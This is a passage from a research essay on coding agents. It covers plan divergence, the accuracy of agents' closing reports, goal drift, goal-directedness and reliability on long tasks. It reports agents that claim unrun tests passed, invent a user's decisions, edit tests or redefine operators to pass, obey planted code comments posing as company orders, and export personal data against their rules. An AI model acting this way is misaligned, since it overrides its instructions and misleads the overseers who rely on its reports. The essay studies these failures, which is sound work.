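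The agent may have dropped other steps for good reason. Only 670 sessions include any of the model's reasoning, usually as a summary of a few words, so an agent that reconsidered a step looks the same as one that forgot it. The user may also have changed the task. In the larger version of the collection, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2 per cent of prompts.

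People don't seem to keep saved plans up to date either. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) screened 36,710 public projects and found 85 plan files, most of which appeared in only one commit (a saved set of changes). More than three quarters came from one project, so the evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that a step can stay in a written plan long after it stops mattering.

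Another 2,829 sessions had a log but no plan that the researchers could recover. The agents in those sessions may have had easy tasks, or may have followed a routine learned in training without writing anything down. The 27.7 per cent therefore covers only sessions in which an agent announced a plan, and the rate for coding agents in general could be quite different.

### Whether departing from the plan did harm

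Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written (odds ratio 1.00, 95 per cent interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that divergence was not deviance, and they consider the interval narrow enough to show no relationship.

The interval still allows for a moderate link between divergence and correction. If the ratio compares complete divergence with none, and developers correct half of the sessions with no divergence, the interval allows a correction rate of 43 to 57 per cent for sessions with complete divergence.

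How much developers later correct an agent's code is also a weak sign of its quality. A developer may leave code alone because the agent already redid it after an objection during the session, or because the developer did not look closely. Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0 per cent of agent-written code survived in sessions where the agent wrote practically everything, compared with 55.9 per cent where the developer also wrote some of the code. They note that the higher figure could mean better code or less scrutiny. Developers also rewrite good code when they change their minds about what they want.

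### Reports that lean towards the plan

To test whether a report R resembles the plan more than the log, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define a "repair" index:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose the plan is read, write, execute, and the agent reads and writes but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, which is coded as write, execute. The plan contains both of these actions and the log contains only write, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The index is positive when the report is closer to the plan and negative when it is closer to the log.

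Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports usually matched the log better when the agent had followed its plan, and matched the plan better when the agent had largely abandoned it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich see this as support for Suchman, who argued that plans are resources for action and that people make their actions look planned when they describe them afterwards. In their reading, agents treated plans as resources by routinely departing from them, then described their actions as if they had followed the plan. They add that the data show neither intent nor false reports about outcomes.

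Part of the correlation follows from the definitions, though. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. Anything the report shares with the plan it then also shares with the log, so the index can't be positive. More generally,

Rep ≤ (|P| / |R|) × Div

The highest possible value of the index therefore rises with divergence, even if the reports have nothing to do with the plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records and the effect hardly changed, but the index's maximum still depends on divergence. A better control would be to pair each plan and log with a report from a different session and measure how much of the correlation remains.

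The sorting rules could also produce the pattern. They classify actions in plans and reports by wording, but actions in the log by tool and command. If they classify "update the tests" as running the tests, they will label the action "execute" in both the plan and the report but "write" in the log. This error raises both divergence and repair. The plan and report may also match because the agent paraphrased the user's request in both.

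The link to Suchman is also weaker than it looks. She described accounts in which people fit a new plan to what had happened, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a return to the old plan, which is nearly the reverse. The frequent departures from plans don't settle her dispute with Vera and Simon either, because a strategy as Vera and Simon define it also changes in response to new information.

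### The check that failed

The researchers also checked how many claims in the reports were false. They judged about half the claims with simple rules, such as looking for a file name in the log, and used a language model to judge the rest. A person then judged 99 of the model's cases without seeing its answers.

The model and the person agreed on only 55 of the claims (Cohen's kappa 0.185). The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only 7 that the person accepted, so it was too lenient with the agents. One claim that failed the human check was "All tests pass", from a session whose log contained no test run. Another was that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no command to do so.

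Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of claims lacked support, and their study can't establish how often reports are false or whether they become less truthful as agents depart from their plans. A report that leans towards the plan could still be true in every sentence if it mentions only the planned part of the work.

### Other studies of agents' reports

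In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand. One author annotated the reports against the records and another verified the annotations. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2 per cent). They also built a checker with GPT-6 Astra that caught 87 per cent of such claims with fairly few false alarms, so the failed check probably doesn't mean that models can't check reports.

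Yang and colleagues did not compare reports with plans, but one of their examples shows that a comparison of action types would miss some failures. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the change never reached the proposal that the user had asked it to update. If its plan was to merge, test and push, its divergence would be zero because it took every type of action it had planned.

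They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Only 13 misstated which actions the agent had taken or what those actions had changed, whereas 235 overstated what the work had achieved. If agents mainly restored abandoned plans by claiming to have carried out steps they had skipped, one would expect more of the first kind. Overstated success fits the idea that reports lean towards the goal at least as well as the idea that they lean towards the plan. (Users may notice a broken feature more easily than a skipped step, however.)

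In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6 per cent of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately, and that share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 even as objections became rarer overall. Developers complained when an agent ignored their instructions about plans, for example to reuse an existing to-do list or to mark tasks as done only after approval, but none of the study's seven kinds of problem was a departure from the agent's own plan. This modestly supports the view that such departures are often harmless, though the study counted only what developers objected to in the conversation.

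Severe cases are much rarer. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce counted only overstated success that was blatant or had serious consequences, and found it in 1.8 per cent of SWE-chat sessions. One agent was supposed to interview the user before planning some work, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one and recorded these as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

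An agent may sometimes submit its plan in place of a report of what it did. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes with a description for reviewers). Their scoring method flagged 1.7 per cent as clearly inconsistent with the code, though it missed nearly half of such cases in a hand-labelled sample. Among 432 descriptions that people judged at least partly inconsistent, the most common fault was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some agents may have written the description first and never updated it.

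*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports more favourable results: agents' descriptions generally match their code and score slightly higher than people's on measures of similarity. But a description with one false claim and nine true ones would probably score well too.

### What a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that the closing message referred to only about one action in eleven. The share is low mostly because the messages were short. The median message made four claims, and each claim could match at most one action, so it could cover at most 7 per cent of a 59-action log. Even a sentence such as "I updated all twelve files" counts as a reference to a single action. The share of actions left out was 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later corrected the work, although Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write in their abstract that there was no such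 difference.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked 4,799 questions about the state of the work at different points in 37 benchmark tasks, including questions about failures, risks and decisions. A model that read only the agent's reports scored 52.0 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent for one that read the full record. Often the reports mentioned the matter but without enough detail to answer the question. In one task, the agent had worked out that changing a password could cause a server error for some users on a second device, but its progress reports didn't convey this. The agents themselves scored 93.6 per cent when asked directly, but a supervisor who has read only the reports may not know what to ask.

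## Whether a changed plan means a changed goal

An agent that abandons its plan may still be pursuing the same goal. A developer who asks for a bug fix usually won't mind a skipped step if the bug is gone. It matters much more if the agent has stopped trying to fix the bug or has started trying to do something else. Goal persistence means continuing to pursue the same goal when the plan has to change, so counting abandoned steps can't measure it.

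### Four events that look alike in a log

Suppose an agent plans to find a fault, write a test that reproduces it, patch the code and run the test, but the log contains a patch and no new test. At least four things could have happened.

| Event | Example | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent revised its plan for the same goal | It found an old test that already reproduced the bug | Delete the old test, and the agent finds another way to check its patch |
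| It forgot a step | The plan dropped out of the prompt during compaction | Remind the agent, and it writes the test |
| Its goal drifted | It spent more and more of its time tidying the code | Compare early and late steps, and the share spent on the bug falls |
| It adopted a new goal | It read a comment asking for a new feature and began to build it | Fix the bug for the agent, and it carries on with the feature |

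Most of these checks require someone to intervene in a run, and they aren't foolproof. For instance, a reminder could bring back a drifting agent as well as a forgetful one.

On long tasks, compaction can make an agent forget the task's constraints, or the reasons for its earlier decisions, if the summary leaves them out, as *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out. For *CompAct-Bench* (2026), researchers took long runs that had succeeded, replaced the history at an intermediate point with a summary, and had an agent continue from there. Twelve leading models completed the task 56.7 per cent of the time on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5, completed it 68.5 per cent of the time. Some of these runs might have failed even with the full history, but an agent that fails because a summary omitted a file name hasn't changed its goal.

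New goals have also arisen in practice. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI pursued an aim that nobody had assigned to them.

### An agent that edits the tests

Suppose a developer tells an agent to make some failing tests pass. The agent looks for the fault, fails to find it, and then changes the tests to accept the broken code. Its plan has changed, but whether its goal has changed depends on what the goal was.

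Taken literally, the instruction is to make the tests pass, and the agent has found another way to do that, which would be a new plan for the same goal. But the developer wanted working code and mentioned the tests only as a way to check it. If the agent first tried to produce working code and later settled for passing tests, its goal drifted. Or it may have aimed to pass the tests from the start, perhaps because its training rewarded that, and repairing the code was just the first method it tried. In that case, its goal was wrong all along and did not change during the run.

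One way to separate these readings is to make the two goals conflict. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters existing coding tasks so that the written specification contradicts the unit tests. An agent can't satisfy both, so one that passes the tests must have departed from the specification. Some agents changed the tests, while others used more elaborate tricks, such as redefining what an operator like "equals" does. The wording of the prompt also affected how often agents cheated, so part of the behaviour may come from how an agent interprets the request.

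A pass on an impossible task shows which goal the agent acted on in the end, but not whether it ever had the goal of meeting the specification. To call the change goal drift, a researcher would need evidence from earlier in the run, such as several honest attempts to meet the specification.

Forgetting is easier to rule out, because agents sometimes mention a rule just before they appear to break it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists suspicious behaviours by coding agents, including one agent that quoted an instruction that it didn't have to modify the tests "in any way" and then created a new test file in the project's test directory. But writing a separate test to reproduce a bug is ordinary practice and breaks the rule only on a strict reading, so this case looks more like a plan adjusted to fit a rule than a change of goal.

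### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Drift is easier to detect when the assigned goal and its rival call for opposite actions. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a study of goal drift, an agent managed investments for a fictional firm. Its standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent saw new share prices and could buy and sell. It also received news reports and emails that favoured the rival goal, in this case profit, but did not tell it to change its goal. One email argued that the agent could help pension funds by putting profit first.

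To score drift, Arike and colleagues compared each run with a run that had no such pressure:

drift = φ_b − φ_e (or 0 if this is negative)

Here φ_b is the fraction of the available money that the agent invested without pressure in stocks suited to its goal, and φ_e is the same fraction under pressure. If the agent invested 80 per cent this way without pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score is 0.2.

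The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Telling agents that this was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the rival goal nearly eliminated the drift. Much of the original drift may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted their instructions. A fund manager who is told to maximise profit and then hears from worried stakeholders might reasonably conclude that profit isn't the only thing that matters.

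In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then notice that it had and switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it sometimes kept shares it should have sold.

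The agents were generally better at buying the right new shares than at selling the wrong old ones. An agent that puts all its new money towards the assigned goal but keeps the wrong old shares has left part of the job undone, though it probably has not changed its goal.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents continue whatever pattern is in their prompt. But an agent that copies gibberish can't buy shares, and the formula counts that as maximum drift. The experiment shows that bad examples can disrupt an agent, which is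 different from giving it a new goal.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models mostly resist this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal with almost no drift.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. The takeover is artificial, but agents do continue each other's work, and a compacted history from one agent could pass its mistakes to the next.

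Some of this inherited drift again looks like unfinished work. After taking over from GPT-4o mini in a run with a temporary goal, most models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the agent to use its whole budget, including shares it already held. In the simpler takeover experiment, adding that explicit requirement made GPT-5 mini recover fully, which suggests that it had misunderstood the task.

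They also tested agents in a hospital emergency room scenario, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from administrators and the deaths of critically ill patients put pressure on the agents to treat the sickest first. Most models kept to the assigned rule, and most recovered better after a takeover than they had in the fund. A high drift score here would mean that the agent had started prioritizing patients by medical need, so whether drift is bad depends on the original goal.

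### Rules that coding agents stop following

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied the question in software development. An agent received 12 feature requests in random order, along with a standing rule about how to write the features. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. In one version, the rule was to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of checking again before sensitive operations, and the arguments were for better security.

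In ten runs, GPT-5 mini followed this rule at the start but was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. A second model, which read the runs for signs of intention, judged that the agent had explicitly planned these violations, so forgetting doesn't explain them. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the agent showed no comparable drift.

In the same study, another rule told agents to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule more often as the run went on, even without hostile comments, but the second model found no sign that either agent had planned to. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these agents simply failed to follow the constraint. A graph shows rising violations in both this case and the previous one, and only the agents' messages distinguish them.

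The planned violations don't clearly amount to a new goal either. GPT-5 mini kept building the features the user had asked for but dropped a rule about how to build them. Some comments in the code looked like orders from the company. In a version about privacy, one comment was worded as a mandatory compliance notice whose rules applied immediately. An agent that obeys such a notice may believe it is following a newer instruction from the same employer. It would be wrong about who had the authority to change the rule, and anyone able to add comments to the code could exploit that mistake.

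Agents can also drift away from caution. Grok Code Fast 1 was required to anonymise personal data, but after comments complaining that this reduced accuracy, it sometimes exported the full records and told the user it had done so.

### The deflationary argument

The evidence on plans suggests an argument that agents have less to do with goals than they seem to:

1. To pursue a goal coherently over a long task, an agent needs a plan that governs its actions.
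2. The plans of language-model agents don't govern their actions, since the agents routinely reorder, skip and abandon steps.
3. So language-model agents don't pursue goals coherently over long tasks.

The premise about language-model agents has exceptions, because an executor written in code can make an agent take its steps in order. The premise that coherence needs a governing plan has a bigger problem. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit by asking whether an animal chooses actions for their outcomes. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food is acting out of habit if it keeps pressing at the same rate when it no longer wants the food. By this standard, an agent shows that it has a goal when it reaches the same end by different means as circumstances change. Sticking to a plan that has stopped working looks more like habit.

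An agent can reach a goal without a governing plan. Suchman's Trukese navigator reaches the island without a charted course, and Chapman's program Blockhead copies a stack of blocks without a list of future moves. The argument therefore needs a weaker premise, perhaps that an agent on a long task must keep track of what it has done and what remains. That is plausible, but a record of progress isn't a plan, and an agent can keep such a record while ignoring every plan it wrote.

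Someone who defends the conclusion could leave plans out of the argument and claim that the goal itself has too little influence on what these agents do. Researchers have measured that influence more directly.

### How fully agents use their abilities

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

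GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities.

In one task, the agent had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were off by about 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well each model could estimate a block's height, then simulated the towers it would build with estimates that good. If, for example, random pairs of blocks averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the agent's towers 16.5, the agent would score (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. An agent that measured poorly could still score 1 by doing as well as its measuring skills allowed.

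Most models fell short, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the right goal and a sensible plan but took too few measurements. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and built a poor pair of towers anyway.

The models did better when the environment interfered with their actions. In another task, they had to arrange blocks into two towers of similar height while one action in five was replaced by a random one. To finish, an agent had to notice that a block was in the wrong place and find new moves that led to the same towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on this task, though neither did it perfectly. This small example of reaching the same goal by different means counts against the claim that agents need a governing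 plan to pursue a goal coherently.

Everitt and colleagues also knocked down a tower of up to 15 blocks while the agent was building it. The agent could then give up or start again. Models that had scored higher on the main tasks tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. Effort depended partly on the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash built worse towers when told that its answer didn't matter, and better ones when told to "really go for it". All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

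A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that an agent's behaviour remained robust to task changes that did not increase difficulty, although irrelevant objects that resembled a goal could still distract it.

### Consistent errors and random ones

If an agent pursues the wrong goal, one would expect it to fail in the same way each time. If it has no stable goal, its failures should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to split a model's errors into two parts:

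error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts at the same task. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence."

For example, suppose a bug fix has to pass two tests, and two agents each try it four times.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
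|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A passes | Test 1 | Test 1 | Test 1 | Test 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B passes | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 1 | Test 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both agents fail half the tests, so both have an error of 0.5. Agent A always fails in the same way, while half of Agent B's error comes from inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, safety questions and bug fixes, at least 30 times per question. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and possibly less, on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably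 look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

For bug fixes, the measure counts rare failures as incoherent almost by definition. If an agent passes a single test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. An agent that fails once in a hundred attempts therefore scores 0.99, while one that fails 99 times scores 0.01. This doesn't explain the link between length and incoherence, because the longer and shorter attempts at the same bug had similar average scores. But an attempt may be long because the agent was already struggling, so the extra steps needn't have caused the inconsistency.

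An agent's errors are also uncertain evidence of its goals. Agent A may always fail the second test because it learned an outdated version of some library. Agent B may be trying to fix the bug every time and making different mistakes. An agent whose attempts vary may still have been coherent within each one.

This study could easily miss failures like editing tests. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what people wanted. They write that where the two don't match, they would worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. An agent trained to get tests to pass by any means might edit them very reliably.

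### Success on long tasks as a sign of wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2023 that success on long tasks and having goals are more or less the same thing. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A long task in the real world brings obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that changes its target at each obstacle won't reliably reach the target it started with.
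3. So a system that reliably succeeds must keep finding ways around obstacles towards the same outcome.
4. A system that does this wants the outcome, in a purely behavioural sense that leaves open what happens inside it.
5. So systems that succeed at long tasks will want things in this sense.

For Soares, a changed plan means the opposite of what it means in the deflationary argument. He would expect a capable agent to abandon plans often, because it keeps its target fixed and treats everything else as replaceable. Agre and Chapman's walkers likewise kept heading for the subway when they went around the fence.

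Some evidence suggests that adaptability and success go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between models' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, and their scores on real bug fixes. But models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability caused the success.

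Soares also claimed, with less support, that the outcome a system pursues may differ from the one its developers trained it for or its users asked for. His main argument doesn't establish this, because a coding agent that steers around every obstacle to fix the bug it was given would satisfy all five steps. His claim needs evidence that the agent's target differs from the assigned one, a question that the drift experiments and the edited tests address.

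### Where the persistence comes from

Critics of Soares's argument replied that a system can reach a distant goal without containing anything that wants it. At each step, the scaffold in effect prompts the model for the next action toward some goal, and the model responds. The prompt contains the user's request, the task list contains the unfinished items, and a failing test shows that the work isn't done. These all restate the goal, so the model doesn't have to keep it between calls. Given a different request, the same model would help with that instead.

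Ordinary code can supply much of the persistence. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to keep collecting distinct, valid items until an outside checker had confirmed a set number. Agents often made sensible individual moves but submitted duplicates or stopped too early. With a controller that tracked what the agent had already found, success reached 69 to 78 per cent and the duplicates disappeared. On another kind of task, a controller that kept a list of outstanding work reached 25 to 50 per cent success, while a standard controller and one that only checked for completion finished no tasks. Cai and colleagues conclude that doing each step well and continuing until the job is done are separate requirements.

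Soares could accept all this, because his definition applies to whatever produces the behaviour. The model and its scaffold together might want something even if the model alone doesn't. But the source of the persistence matters a great deal to a supervisor, because if the goal is only in the prompt, someone can change it by editing a sentence.

Menon and colleagues tested this in the simulated fund. They had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its standing instructions to minimising emissions, without announcing the change, and let it continue for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, consistently kept maximising profit. They may not have noticed the new instructions, or they may have given more weight to their own earlier decisions, which were still in the prompt. With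 reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted the new goal.

Training can also give an agent a lasting preference that isn't in its instructions. In the coding experiments, some comments pushed GPT-5 mini towards security and others pushed it away, but only those pushing towards security had much effect. Unless those comments were more persuasive, the difference came from the model's own preference for security. Editing the goal in the prompt would leave that preference in place.

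## What planning evidence supports in forecasts of long tasks

An agent that keeps the right goal can still fail a long task by making one bad mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, about half of its runs fail within 69 steps.

### Compounding errors and repairs

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this calculation to find the number of steps H that an agent can complete with a success rate s:

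H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Suppose each step of a task succeeds or fails independently, and a single failed step fails the whole task. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps then has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the agent could complete tasks ten times as long.

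The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Allowing for corrections greatly changes the result. If the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do damage, a step ruins the task with probability (1 − p)(1 − r).

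| Accuracy per step | Mistakes repaired | Steps that half of runs survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | None | 69 |
| 0.99 | Half | 138 |
| 0.99 | Nine in ten | 693 |
| 0.999 | None | 693 |
| 0.999 | Nine in ten | 6,931 |

Repairing nine mistakes in ten therefore helps the agent as much as making a tenth as many.

Repair can also matter more than the quality of the first plan. For example, two agents might attempt a 100-step task, each with a 99 per cent chance of carrying out any given step correctly. One has a flawless plan but can't repair mistakes, so it succeeds in 37 per cent of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). The other has a plan with five wrong steps but repairs 90 per cent of all mistakes, including those in the plan. It gets past the five wrong steps with probability 0.9⁵ and the other 95 with probability 0.999⁹⁵, so it succeeds in about 54 per cent of runs.

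The example overstates how much repair helps, since an agent can't take back an email or, usually, a dismissal. If one mistake in ten is irreversible, repairing all the others would let the agent complete tasks at most about ten times as long. Repairs also take extra steps and can introduce new mistakes. In experiments by Oota and colleagues, letting the agent revise its plan lowered the success rate on bug fixes for two of three models.

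### Carrying out a procedure supplied in full

To test how well models execute a correct plan, Sinha and colleagues gave them a dictionary pairing five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The word is in effect the plan for that turn, so the model doesn't have to decide what to do.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it answered without reasoning first. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

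The models became less accurate as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history of a run so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong. They scored the model only on whether it added the right number to its last total, so earlier errors didn't count against it. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after 100 correct turns, but they too made more errors when the history was full of them. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It has the opposite effect to repair, because each mistake makes the next one more likely.

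Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Current agents usually reason before they act, but they also have to use their earlier work, so it is unclear how much reasoning protects them. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning was present in 48 per cent of failures in ALFWorld, a household game, 33 per cent in a shopping test and 20 per cent in a test of general assistants. They admit that these judgements are subjective.

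Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several large models that answered without reasoning first couldn't add more than six. If mistakes were independent and each one made the total wrong, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. It may have made more mistakes and corrected some of them while reasoning.

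*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) drew a bleaker conclusion from similar failures. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small versions but began to fail at seven or eight disks, and soon failed every time. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same size, and the same thing happened with a less familiar puzzle about swapping coloured checkers.

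Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test was at fault. Listing a solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks. One model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

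Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the impossible river crossings. They kept their main conclusion because the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Lawsen suggests that models misjudge how much room they have to write and stop too soon. That could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move early in the list.

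Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled from about eight disks. When two copies took turns, they began to struggle at four. Most of their runs contained no illegal moves, but the copies moved disks back and forth without finishing. The formula pᵗ doesn't account for this failure, because every step can follow the rules without bringing the agent closer to the goal.

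Solution length alone was also a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini reliably solved the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs of people and a boat for four, which can require about 200 moves, but it often failed with five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

These results show that a correct plan isn't enough for a model that has to carry out the steps itself. But a coding agent can write a program and let the computer run it, as Lawsen's models could have done with theirs. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools to measure reasoning, whereas a forecast of what agents can accomplish should include tools. It should also allow for progress since mid-2025, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has solved, without tools, planning problems that take hundreds of steps.

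### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, measures the length of a task in human working time instead of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

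METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs each model on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

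In January 2026, METR (2026) published these estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks:

| Model | 50% time horizon, minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

The longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the trend mainly reflects greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In the earlier arithmetic, this means both p and r have probably risen. The researchers don't say how much each contributed, and it can't be inferred from a horizon, because an agent that makes few mistakes can have the same horizon as one that repairs many.

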